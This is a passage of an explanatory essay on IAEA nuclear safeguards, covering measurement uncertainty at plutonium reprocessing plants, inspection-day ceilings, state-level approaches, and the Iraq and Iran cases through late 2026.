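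Scrap caused a similar problem at the same site. Press reports in the mid-1990s estimated that it contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure well without chemical processing. For heavily contaminated scrap, the available instrument had an uncertainty of 10% to 50%. Even at 10%, inspectors could have been 95% sure of detecting a loss from scrap containing 150 kg of plutonium only if the loss exceeded six SQs. In 1998 the IAEA announced that PNC would spend five years making the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could measure it properly.

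The older reprocessing plant at Tokai was much smaller than Rokkasho, but it had the same difficulty. Cochran estimated that it processed about 90 tonnes of spent fuel a year and that σ was about 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors would have needed a σ below 2.4 kg to detect the loss of one SQ reliably.

In January 2003, Japan announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel should have contained. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, explaining that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was still in the fuel's metal cladding and 29 kg had decayed into americium. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and cladding is especially hard to measure.

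The explanation may well be correct. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the plutonium that had passed through the plant, which is about the discrepancy to expect under the IAEA's standard for reprocessing. But 59 kg is also more than seven SQs, so a plant can meet the measurement standard and still be unable to show that it has not lost enough plutonium for several bombs.

A government could also hide a diversion by overstating how much plutonium it had thrown away, which would bring the MUF back towards zero. Inspectors therefore need to verify what goes into the waste, even though waste is some of the hardest material in the plant to measure.

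### A leak as an accidental test

European plants have had similar trouble. At a closed mixed-oxide fuel plant in Cadarache, France, the operator had estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into a clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg.

The most revealing case was at THORP, a large British reprocessing plant. A pipe leading to one of the tanks where the operator measured incoming material leaked 83 cubic metres of solution onto the plant floor, and nobody noticed for eight months. The solution contained about 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 SQs.

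Several safety detectors were faulty, and the first warning came in March 2005 from the operator's safeguards department, which saw that the plant had received less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained. Finding the leak took another month. Accountancy revealed the loss, but far too slowly to meet a one-month deadline.

The operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" there. After the leak, the operator said its accounting system was not designed to track material that quickly. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff. The leak is strong evidence that the accounts could not have given a prompt warning. It does not prove that a diversion would have gone equally unnoticed, since a thief would also have had to get the plutonium out of the building.

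### Is it enough that accountancy is one layer?

Defenders of safeguards at these plants can reply that no single measure has to catch everything. A government would have to get past the cameras, seals, process monitors and inspectors, and also make its material accounts balance. J. E. Lovett's *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* appeared in July 1990, shortly before Miller's paper, in a symposium collected by the American Physical Society (APS 1990).

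The reply has some force. Suppose the other measures together have an 80% chance of revealing the loss of one SQ, and the yearly balance has a 6% chance. If the two are independent, the combined chance is:

1 − (0.20 × 0.94) ≈ 81%

That is respectable, but almost all of it comes from the other measures, and the 80% is invented for the example. Inspectors can calculate the chance of picking an emptied can, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that a camera would catch a well-planned theft through complex piping.

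The layers are not fully independent either. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the IAEA resolves the doubt by measuring the material. Inspectors can do this in a few days in a store of cans, but in a large reprocessing plant the measurement may be uncertain by ten SQs. Accountancy is therefore weakest where the other layers depend on it, which seems the most serious problem with the layered defence.

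The team that designed the Rokkasho system wrote that the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most when a government is not cooperating. A system that works well in Japan might work badly in a country that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

In 2005, Lyman found little sign that technology had solved Miller's problem since 1990, because the IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants. The 2022 glossary still gives 1%, but the agency set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants could normally achieve, so they don't show what the best plants can do today. Johnson gave a better indication in 2006, when she considered an uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% at Rokkasho. She acknowledged that even this was far too high to detect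 the loss of one SQ. Detecting that loss with yearly balances would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

The critics differ mainly in how far they take the argument. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, and thought it fair to judge safeguards by those goals. Kuperman and his co-authors consider it imprudent to build or expand such plants until safeguards improve substantially. Cochran thought adequate accounting was probably impossible at plants that handle large amounts of weapon-usable material in bulk. Their arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether countries should give up reprocessing also depends on how much those countries value the plutonium as fuel and how much they trust the cameras and monitors.

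### Why the most dangerous material is hard to measure

The same formula, 3.29σ, shows how the difficulty varies between plants. The table uses the IAEA's standard uncertainties and assumes one balance a year.

| Plant | Material handled in a year | σ | Smallest loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU fuel plant | 200 tonnes of uranium at 3% | 600 kg | 0.8 SQ |
| Larger LEU fuel plant | 600 tonnes of uranium at 3% | 1,800 kg | 2.4 SQs |
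| Tokai reprocessing plant | 0.8 tonnes of plutonium | 8 kg | 3.3 SQs |
| Rokkasho reprocessing plant | 8 tonnes of plutonium | 80 kg | 33 SQs |

Size is part of the problem, and even a big LEU plant can lose more than one SQ without reliably triggering an alarm. But Tokai handled less than a two-hundredth as much material as the smaller fuel plant and was still worse at detecting the loss of one SQ. One SQ of plutonium is only 8 kg, so the measurements have to be much more precise, but they are less precise because the plutonium arrives in intensely radioactive fuel and some of it ends up in sludge and scrap.

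Grading inspections by danger sends more effort to plutonium, as it should. In a store, inspectors can use that effort to measure 88 cans instead of 32, which raises the chance of detection from 50% to 90%. At a large reprocessing plant, extra inspectors can take more samples and watch more of the process, but they cannot remove a systematic error that every measurement shares.

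## Dividing inspection days among plants and countries

The IAEA has to decide how many inspectors to send to each plant. The governments that negotiated INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, limited that choice by setting a ceiling on routine inspection, with a higher ceiling for plants that have more dangerous material. Below that ceiling, the IAEA at first divided its effort mainly by plant and material. Since 2001 it has also varied the effort by country, which has caused more argument than the ceilings did.

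### Weighing material in effective kilograms

A ceiling that covers every kind of plant needs a single unit for plutonium, reactor fuel and natural uranium. The negotiators finished in 1971, six years before the IAEA had values for the significant quantity (SQ), so they instead used the effective kilogram, defined in paragraph 104 of the agreement. The right-hand column shows one SQ in effective kilograms.

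| Material | Effective kilograms | One SQ in effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight in kg | 8 |
| Uranium enriched to 1% or more | Weight in kg × enrichment² | 22.5 at 90%, 5 at 20%, 3 at 4% |
| Uranium between 0.5% and 1%, including natural uranium | Weight in kg × 0.0001 | 1 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or less, and thorium | Weight in kg × 0.00005 | 1 |

The formula squares the enrichment, expressed as a fraction (4% is 0.04), so a kilogram of uranium-235 counts for more when it is more concentrated. It counts as 0.04 effective kilograms in 4% fuel and 0.9 in 90% uranium.

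The effective kilogram does not match the amounts needed for a weapon very well. One SQ of 90% uranium counts as almost three times as many effective kilograms as one SQ of plutonium, although the IAEA gives both the same deadline for detection. The mismatch does little harm, because the IAEA uses effective kilograms to limit inspections and SQs to plan them.

The smallest sites, with a stock and yearly throughput of no more than five effective kilograms each, get at most one routine inspection a year. Five effective kilograms equals 5 kg of plutonium, about 3.1 tonnes of uranium fuel enriched to 4%, or 50 tonnes of natural uranium.

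### The ceiling for each kind of plant

Above five effective kilograms, the agreement counts inspection in man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a man-year. Paragraph 80 gives three formulas, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

- Reactors and sealed stores: 1/6 of a man-year, or 50 man-days
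- Other plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%: 30 × √E man-days, with a minimum ceiling of 1.5 man-years, or 450 man-days
- All other plants: 1/3 of a man-year + 0.4 × E man-days, or 100 + 0.4E

Here is what they give for three plants of different kinds:

| Plant | E | Calculation | Ceiling in man-days | Man-days per SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium | 1,000 | 30 × √1,000 | 949 | 7.6 |
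| Fuel plant with 400 tonnes of 4% uranium | 640 | 100 + 0.4 × 640 | 356 | 1.7 |
| Plant with 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium | 100 | 100 + 0.4 × 100 | 140 | 1.4 |

The plutonium plant has far less material by weight, and fewer SQs than the fuel plant, but its ceiling is the highest of the three. The ceilings therefore follow the same principle as paragraph 6(c), under which the IAEA is to concentrate on material that could readily go into a weapon.

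Because the ceiling rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, a plant with four times as much plutonium has a ceiling only twice as high. For a plant like Rokkasho, with 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the ceiling is 2,683 man-days, while eight plants with 1,000 kg each would together allow about 7,590.

It makes some sense to give bigger plants fewer days for each SQ. Inspectors have to read the records, check the instruments and attend the stocktaking at any plant, and this work does not grow in proportion to the plant's size. But other work does grow with the stock. In a store of identical cans, inspectors need roughly twice as many measurements when the number of SQs doubles. A large reprocessing plant also gets fewer days for each SQ than a small one, though its yearly balance may be uncertain by ten SQs. More days would not remove that uncertainty, but they would let inspectors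 watch more of the process.

The formulas also contain some abrupt steps. A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium can have at most one routine inspection a year. With 6 kg, it is over the five-kilogram limit, and the ceiling becomes 450 man-days, the lowest ceiling for its class. The square root doesn't raise that ceiling until the laboratory has more than 225 kg.

The inspection ceiling also jumps at 5% enrichment. A plant with 100 tonnes of uranium at 4.95% has a ceiling of 198 man-days. At 5.05% the ceiling is 479 man-days, although the plant has only 4% more effective kilograms.

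This second step is useful for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), all of which is enriched above 5%. A fuel plant with five tonnes of uranium at 19.75% would have the same ceiling of 450 man-days as one with five tonnes at 20%, which counts as highly enriched. The IAEA could therefore inspect HALEU plants much more closely without asking governments to change the ceiling or the 20% line.

### How much of the ceiling inspectors need

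Paragraph 78 obliges the IAEA to inspect no more than effective safeguards require, so it need not use all the inspection effort the ceiling allows. The IAEA wrote in 2014 that the ceiling for certain types of plant is "often much higher than the Agency actually needs to perform".

Inspectors visit an ordinary power reactor four times a year under the usual deadlines. If two of them stayed for two days each time, they would use 16 man-days out of 50.

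Inspectors have fewer spare days at a sealed plutonium store. It also gets 50 man-days a year, and monthly two-day checks by two inspectors would take 48. The weekly checks Cochran proposed would need at least 52, because even an hour's visit by one inspector counts as a man-day. But the agreement pools the allowances for all the reactors and sealed stores in a country, so in a country with ten reactors, inspectors might have plenty of unused days for the store. The government can ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants.

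The most demanding case, keeping one inspector on site around the clock, takes three man-days every day, or 1,095 a year. That is more than the 949 allowed at the plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium, but well within the 2,683 allowed at a plant of Rokkasho's size. The ceiling could therefore prevent round-the-clock inspection at a medium-sized plutonium plant, though the IAEA and the government can agree to raise it if the agency's board finds the change reasonable.

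Reprocessing can easily take up most of a country's inspection allowance. Suppose a country has ten power reactors, the two uranium plants from the earlier example and one large reprocessing plant:

| Facilities | Ceiling in man-days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten power reactors | 500 | 14% |
| Natural uranium plant | 140 | 4% |
| Fuel plant | 356 | 10% |
| Reprocessing plant with 8,000 kg of plutonium a year | 2,683 | 73% |
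| Total | 3,679 | |

These figures are the maximum inspection days allowed. The IAEA would probably use a smaller part of the allowance at the reactors than at the reprocessing plant, so the plant's share of the days actually worked would probably be even higher.

### What the agency does in a year

The IAEA made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its staff verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

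For 2024, the IAEA reported slightly more activity, with over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is an average of a little over two per site, but the number varies widely. A plutonium store with monthly checks accounts for twelve, while many small sites get one at most. The number of visits also doesn't measure effort, because an afternoon at a research reactor and a week-long stocktaking may each count once.

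Xinhua's figure of 191 countries probably counts those where the IAEA applied safeguards rather than those its inspectors visited, since the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 countries in June 2025. Many of these countries have little or no nuclear activity. In July 2014, 95 of them had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection provisions for such countries.

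The IAEA carried out no inspections under the safeguards agreement in the 42 countries that still used the protocol's original text at that time. The other 53 had accepted the revised text, which allows inspections and is not open to a country that has or plans a nuclear facility. By 2025 the agency had decided that it could no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for countries on the original text, because without inspections it did not have enough evidence.

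Money and staff limit inspectors more often than the legal ceilings do. In the five years before its 2014 report, the IAEA took on 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in resources. It could not keep adding visits at the same rate, and the ceilings were no guide to where to cut.

### Why the country began to matter

Under the Safeguards Criteria, inspectors assume that any government may be able to convert the material it diverts. They could drop this assumption for a country if they knew it had no hidden reprocessing plant, but ordinary inspections take place at declared sites, where inspectors would not find one.

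In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model additional protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A government that accepts it gives the agency more information about its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors call these extra visits complementary access.

Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA can conclude at the end of the year only that a country's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the country also has the protocol, the agency may eventually conclude that all of its nuclear material did. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999.

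To reach the broader conclusion, staff assigned to the country compare the government's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and other information, looking for signs of diversion and of undeclared material or activities. An internal committee reviews their report and makes a recommendation to the Director General. The agency repeats the evaluation every year, so a country can later lose the conclusion.

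In 2026 the EU told the IAEA's board that 75 countries had the broader conclusion, while the agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force.

### What changes after the broader conclusion

A country with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, a combination of measures from both agreements that lets the IAEA relax some of its checks at declared sites. By August 2014, 53 countries had done so, including Japan, Canada, Germany and the Holy See. Libya was also among them, even though it had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003.

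The IAEA mainly relaxes its inspection schedule for material that a government would still have to process in another plant, such as spent fuel. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it extends the three-month deadline at reactors to a year. A power reactor running on low-enriched uranium then needs one scheduled visit a year instead of four.

The IAEA may replace some of the other 30 with random visits at short notice, and it also plans complementary access to look for undeclared work elsewhere. This shifts some effort from counting known fuel to searching for any undeclared plant that would make the fuel dangerous.

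The IAEA offered a comparison of budgets in 2014 as evidence that this saves money:

| Countries with comprehensive agreements | Number | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional protocol, but no broader conclusion yet | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| No additional protocol | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

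The agency spent about 0.7% of its budget for each percentage point of the world's safeguarded material in the first group, 4% in the second and more than 10% in the third.

The contrast overstates the savings. A country with one small reactor costs more per kilogram to inspect than a country with fifty large ones under any system, because inspectors still have to travel there and someone has to evaluate its reports. The third group also included Iran and Brazil, whose enrichment plants need far more attention than their modest stocks would suggest. Comparing the same countries before and after they joined integrated safeguards would be a better test. Some saving is still very likely, since a reactor that needs one scheduled visit is cheaper to inspect than one that needs four.

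The relaxation also creates a risk if the broader conclusion is wrong. Suppose a government has hidden a reprocessing plant and removes spent fuel the day after the yearly check. It could finish weapon parts in one to three months, nine to eleven months before the next scheduled check. Under the old deadline, inspectors would have been back within three months. Failing to find the plant would therefore also weaken the check on the fuel. Random visits reduce this risk, but the IAEA has to be more certain that there are no hidden plants than it had to be when it checked the fuel every quarter regardless.

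### Tracing the routes to weapon material

Integrated safeguards at first kept the Criteria as the main basis for inspections and adjusted them for countries with the broader conclusion. The IAEA has since wanted to start with how a particular country could obtain weapon material, and then choose inspections that would reveal it doing so. The resulting plan is called a state-level approach.

One reason was how inspectors had come to use the Criteria. In the 1980s, staff worked out how someone might divert material from each type of plant and chose activities that would detect the diversion, but they wrote down only the activities. Inspectors could complete every item without asking whether it still served its purpose, and the IAEA itself called this working "mechanistically".

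The new planning starts with acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible ways a country could acquire material suitable for a weapon and break each into steps. They do not analyse how the country would build the rest of the weapon.

The IAEA gives the example of a country with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor, both declared. One path has four steps:

1. The government diverts uranium from the conversion plant.
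2. It makes the uranium into targets, pieces designed for irradiation, at a secret workshop.
3. It irradiates the targets in the research reactor, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium.
4. It separates the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant.

Each step becomes something for inspectors to detect, which the IAEA calls a technical objective. They can verify the uranium at the conversion plant and look for unrecorded irradiation at the reactor. For the two secret sites, they depend on satellite images, published research and, if the country has an additional protocol, complementary access.

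Planners do not have to watch every step equally closely, because catching any one of them exposes the whole path. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting each step, and the chances are independent. Their chance of detecting at least one is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

To raise this to 90%, they could increase the chance at any one step from 30% to 71% and leave the other three unchanged. If monitoring the reactor is cheaper than searching for a workshop, they can spend the money at the reactor. The percentages are invented, and nobody can calculate the chance of finding a secret plant as precisely as the chance of picking an emptied can. But the example shows why one plan for a whole country can cost less than separate plans for each of its plants.

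The agency then gives each objective a priority, which determines how often and how intensively inspectors work on it. The priority depends partly on what the country is technically able to do, how close the step is to weapon material, whether inspectors have an effective way to detect the step, and how many paths share it. For example, in a country with several reactors but no declared reprocessing plant, every route to plutonium requires a secret reprocessing plant, so looking for one covers all of those routes.

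Where possible, planners identify more than one way to meet each objective so that they can compare costs. They also set a performance target for how well inspectors should meet each objective. At the end of the year, the agency checks whether inspectors did the planned work and whether it met the target. Inspectors could satisfy the old Criteria by making every scheduled visit, but a performance target also requires the visits to be good enough to reveal a diversion.

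The change is smaller for countries without the broader conclusion. The IAEA said in 2014 that activities from the Criteria would remain the primary basis for checking these countries' declared sites, with some flexibility. For the five nuclear powers and the three countries with agreements on particular items, analysts look only at how someone could misuse the plants under safeguards or remove material from them, because the agreements do not cover the country as a whole.

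### The dispute over treating countries differently

The Director General described the state-level approach to the board in August 2013, and some member states questioned it the following month. The agency held six technical meetings with governments between January and July 2014 and published a longer explanation that August.

The objection to weighting by country is that it relies on judgement and treats countries unequally. Under the Criteria, a government could expect the same number of inspections as its neighbour for the same type of reactor. Under a state-level approach, it may receive four visits while its neighbour receives one, because officials in Vienna have reached different conclusions about the two countries. The agency depends on the cooperation of the governments it inspects, and few of them would welcome being ranked by trustworthiness.

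The IAEA replied that the analysis is technical. It examines what a country could do with its plants, materials and skills, and makes no judgement about whether the government intends to do it. Staff may consider only six factors specific to the country:

- its type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- its nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its national or regional accounting system
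- whether the IAEA can use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring
- how it cooperates with the agency
- the agency's experience of working there

The IAEA said that the factors are objective and exclude political considerations. It promised to follow the same procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement, to have a committee review each new approach and to consult the government concerned. The approach would give inspectors no new rights, and the agency said it did not aim to shift effort from one group of countries to another.

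The agency could also cite paragraph 81 of the model agreement, which requires the IAEA to consider more than the form of the material when it decides how much to inspect below the ceiling. The other factors include the quality of the national accounting system, its independence from plant operators, the country's fuel cycle and how far its nuclear industry depends on other countries. Governments had therefore agreed by 1971 that two identical plants might deserve different treatment. The uniformity that critics wanted to protect came largely from the Criteria, which the IAEA itself began writing in the 1980s.

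That is a good answer on the law, but the claim to be purely technical is overstated. Whether a country has a shielded laboratory is a fact, but whether it could secretly build a reprocessing plant within a year is an estimate on which competent engineers may disagree. "Cooperation" is even harder to assess objectively, because a government that refuses an inspector's request may be hiding something or just defending what it sees as its legal rights.

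Judgement matters most in the broader conclusion, which decides whether a country gets the largest relaxation. The IAEA draws a conclusion when it has found nothing that "in its judgement" would amount to a safeguards concern. Other governments can supply some of the evidence, including details of refused exports and information collected by what the agency calls national means, which would cover intelligence. The IAEA says the overwhelming majority of its information comes from the inspected countries and its own work, and that it checks the rest rigorously. A government with powerful rivals may still worry about what those rivals choose to pass on.

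Leaving out intentions also has a drawback. Countries with advanced nuclear industries have the most paths to weapon material and the shortest ones, so a strictly technical analysis would direct a lot of inspection effort at Japan and Germany. The broader conclusion has the opposite effect, because it allows fewer checks in those same countries. Inspectors can't use path analysis to tell which of two equally skilled countries secretly wants a bomb, only to decide where to look for evidence in both.

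The additional protocol raises a different question of fairness. Governments may refuse it, but those that do cannot receive the broader conclusion and so cannot have integrated safeguards. They may see the extra visits as a penalty for exercising a right. The IAEA's position is more convincing here, because it has less information about these countries and needs more checks at declared sites to compensate. The IAEA also makes the same offer to every country with a comprehensive agreement, which is a reasonable standard of equal treatment even if the number of visits differs.

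Other governments cannot easily tell whether the agency meets that standard. State-level approaches are internal documents, and the IAEA discusses the relevant parts of each only with the country concerned, so a government that suspects its neighbour of getting easier terms cannot compare the two plans. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of priorities would show a potential diverter which steps inspectors watch least. But the agency could publish the average number of inspection days for each type of plant, separately for countries with and without the broader conclusion. That would let governments check for unequal treatment without revealing the plan for any one country.

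## How the goals fared in Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran have both seriously tested the IAEA's planning goals. In 1990 Iraq planned to extract highly enriched uranium (HEU) from inspected reactor fuel between two IAEA inspections. Iran has openly kept inspectors away from a much larger stock of HEU since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Iraq's plan for its reactor fuel

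Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Soviet Union and France had supplied HEU fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, near Baghdad. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to turn that fuel into one weapon by about April 1991. Engineers were to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium chemically and enrich part of it further in a small set of centrifuges.

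Inspectors came to Tuwaitha only about twice a year. The fresh fuel alone held less than one significant quantity (SQ), so the monthly deadline did not apply to it. The rest counted as irradiated, although some had spent so little time in a reactor that its radioactivity would have been little obstacle. Iraq planned to use both kinds together. Cochran and Paine's worry about a government combining several small stocks was therefore realistic, and in Iraq the stocks were at one site.

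An inspection in November 1990 found all the fuel in place. The next one, six months later, would have been in May 1991, after Iraq's target date, so Iraq could have removed the fuel the day after the inspectors left and worked undisturbed all winter. Monthly visits would probably have exposed the removal while the engineers were still extracting uranium, if Iraq had kept letting inspectors in during the crisis.

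The American-led bombing campaign of January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any HEU. Iraq might have missed its target date anyway, since it had not finished designing the weapon. The IAEA learned of the plan only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. Inspectors had verified the fuel correctly in November 1990, but they could not tell from the count what Iraq intended to do with it.

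### The programme outside the accounts

Iraq was also working on a much bigger secret project. After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides. Inspectors then found an effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned, as well as work on centrifuges and weapon design. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the reactors that inspectors had been visiting for years.

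Iraq's project had produced far less than one SQ of enriched uranium by 1991, but Iraq was building plants meant to make much more. It had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium, partly by misusing a reactor under safeguards.

More frequent inspections would not have exposed the enrichment project, because all the IAEA's planning figures applied to material that Iraq had declared. Even if inspectors had measured every fuel element at Tuwaitha each week, with a detection probability of 100%, they would have had almost no chance of finding an undeclared building full of electromagnets.

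### What the IAEA changed afterwards

In 1992, the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections at undeclared sites, a right it had hardly used. The agency asked North Korea for such an inspection in 1993, and North Korea refused.

The board also wanted to hear about new plants much sooner. Under the original rule, a government did not have to send design information until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build. This gives inspectors years to plan, and it makes building a plant without telling them a breach in itself.

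In the mid-1990s, inspectors began wiping surfaces at nuclear sites and testing the dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. The additional protocol followed in 1997, and the state-level approaches came later. These reforms addressed the hidden programme more than the crash plan. They left the one-month goal and the SQ unchanged.

### Iran's stock in significant quantities

Iran's case is almost the reverse of Iraq's, because the IAEA knew about the most worrying material and had measured nearly all of it. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, the agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. All but about 834 kg of this was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges. The IAEA gives only an upper limit for the enrichment of each batch, so the last two columns below are upper bounds.

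| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 at most | SQs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Total | 9,040.5 kg | 650.4 kg | 16.7 |

The 60% uranium makes up about 5% of the weight and 63% of the SQs. The 20% batch is on the boundary between the two uranium values. If all of it were slightly below 20%, it would count as 0.5 SQ, and the 60% uranium's share of the SQs would rise to about two-thirds.

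Even this understates how much the 60% uranium matters, because the IAEA counts uranium-235 the same at 60% enrichment as at 20%. To reach 90%, a plant starting from 5% has to remove about 19 kg of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. Starting from 20%, it has to remove about 4 kg, and from 60%, only about half a kilogram. Effective kilograms, which rise with the square of the enrichment, reflect more of this difference, and by that measure the 60% uranium makes up 87% of the total.

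Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

The agency reported that it had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg, about a fifth of an SQ, was an estimate based partly on the plants' operating records. Accountancy had therefore worked for Iran's most dangerous declared material up to the eve of the war.

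### From one month to seventeen

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium.

On 30 July, 47 days after the attacks started, the IAEA wrote to remind Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for one SQ of HEU was one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. Inspectors normally use this goal for planning, but here the agency used it as a diplomatic argument.

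Iran let inspectors return to the Bushehr power reactor in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA then announced inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first admitted inspectors to only one, a research reactor in Tehran. By November they had reached several more facilities but none of the bombed sites. After five months without access to the HEU, the IAEA called its verification "long overdue".

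The agency's board passed a resolution that month asking for regular reports on Iran's stockpile. Iran responded the same day by declaring the Cairo agreement terminated.

By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility with nuclear material at least once, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for over eight months. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

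In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but they did not. In September, speaking for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, Sonia Farrey told the board that the agency had entered no declared facility since June (Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*).

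Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites. By then the agency had missed its one-month goal seventeen months in a row. On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", and the public record shows no change since.

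### The reactor that still had its visits

Inspectors visited Bushehr between 1 and 3 June 2026 for what the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls a "regular quarterly verification activity". They visited again from 12 to 15 September. The reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

| Material in Iran | IAEA's deadline | Checks up to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
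| HEU linked to the bombed sites | 1 month | None since mid-June 2025 |
| Low-enriched uranium at the bombed sites | 1 year | None since mid-June 2025 |
| Spent fuel at Bushehr | 3 months | June and September 2026 |

This is the opposite of what graded inspection is meant to produce, and the IAEA did not choose it. The agency decides how often it wants to inspect each kind of material, but the government controls access, and Iran let inspectors see material it would need a reprocessing plant to use in a weapon. Routine visits to Bushehr are useful, but looking only at the number of inspections in Iran would give a much better impression than the material justifies. Iran itself used the count this way in November 2025, when it reminded the agency that inspectors had carried out eleven inspections since August.

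### Iran's reasons

Iran says that normal inspections are impossible while other countries threaten to attack. It has not said that the goals are wrong or that its HEU is harmless. In a letter of February 2026, it called such inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its security. In November it pointed to "persistent, explicit, and public threats by the President of the United States". It also said it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allowed.

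Confidentiality is another concern. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran told the IAEA that nobody should be able to disclose or exploit what inspectors learned. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), the law suspending cooperation also cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, summarises Iranian ambassador Reza Najafi's argument that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect and blames the victim.

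Some of this has merit. The attacks did cause the first interruption, and the IAEA judged Iran too dangerous for its staff. A report listing where 440.9 kg of HEU is stored would also help anyone planning to bomb it. Safeguards require a government to reveal its most sensitive sites, and the planners who set the goals in the 1970s do not seem to have allowed for the risk that disclosure could make those sites targets.

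But the reasons do not fit Iran's conduct very well. Iran told the agency four times in the spring of 2026 about attacks on the Bushehr site, where satellite images showed damage about 350 metres from the reactor, yet it still admitted inspectors there in June. Danger alone does not explain which sites Iran kept closed to inspectors. The IAEA had also offered to discuss special arrangements, and to review the plans of one site at an office in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran did not take up either offer. Grossi argued that Iran could not legally make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", and the safeguards agreement contains no wartime exception that would help Iran.

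The four Western powers add that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents access. Iran is unlikely to accept their word, because one of them, the United States, took part in the attacks. But the IAEA has made the same point and says it could return at short notice.

### What inspectors lose when they stop looking

Inspectors can keep relying on an earlier measurement as long as seals and cameras leave no gap in the record. They call this continuity of knowledge.

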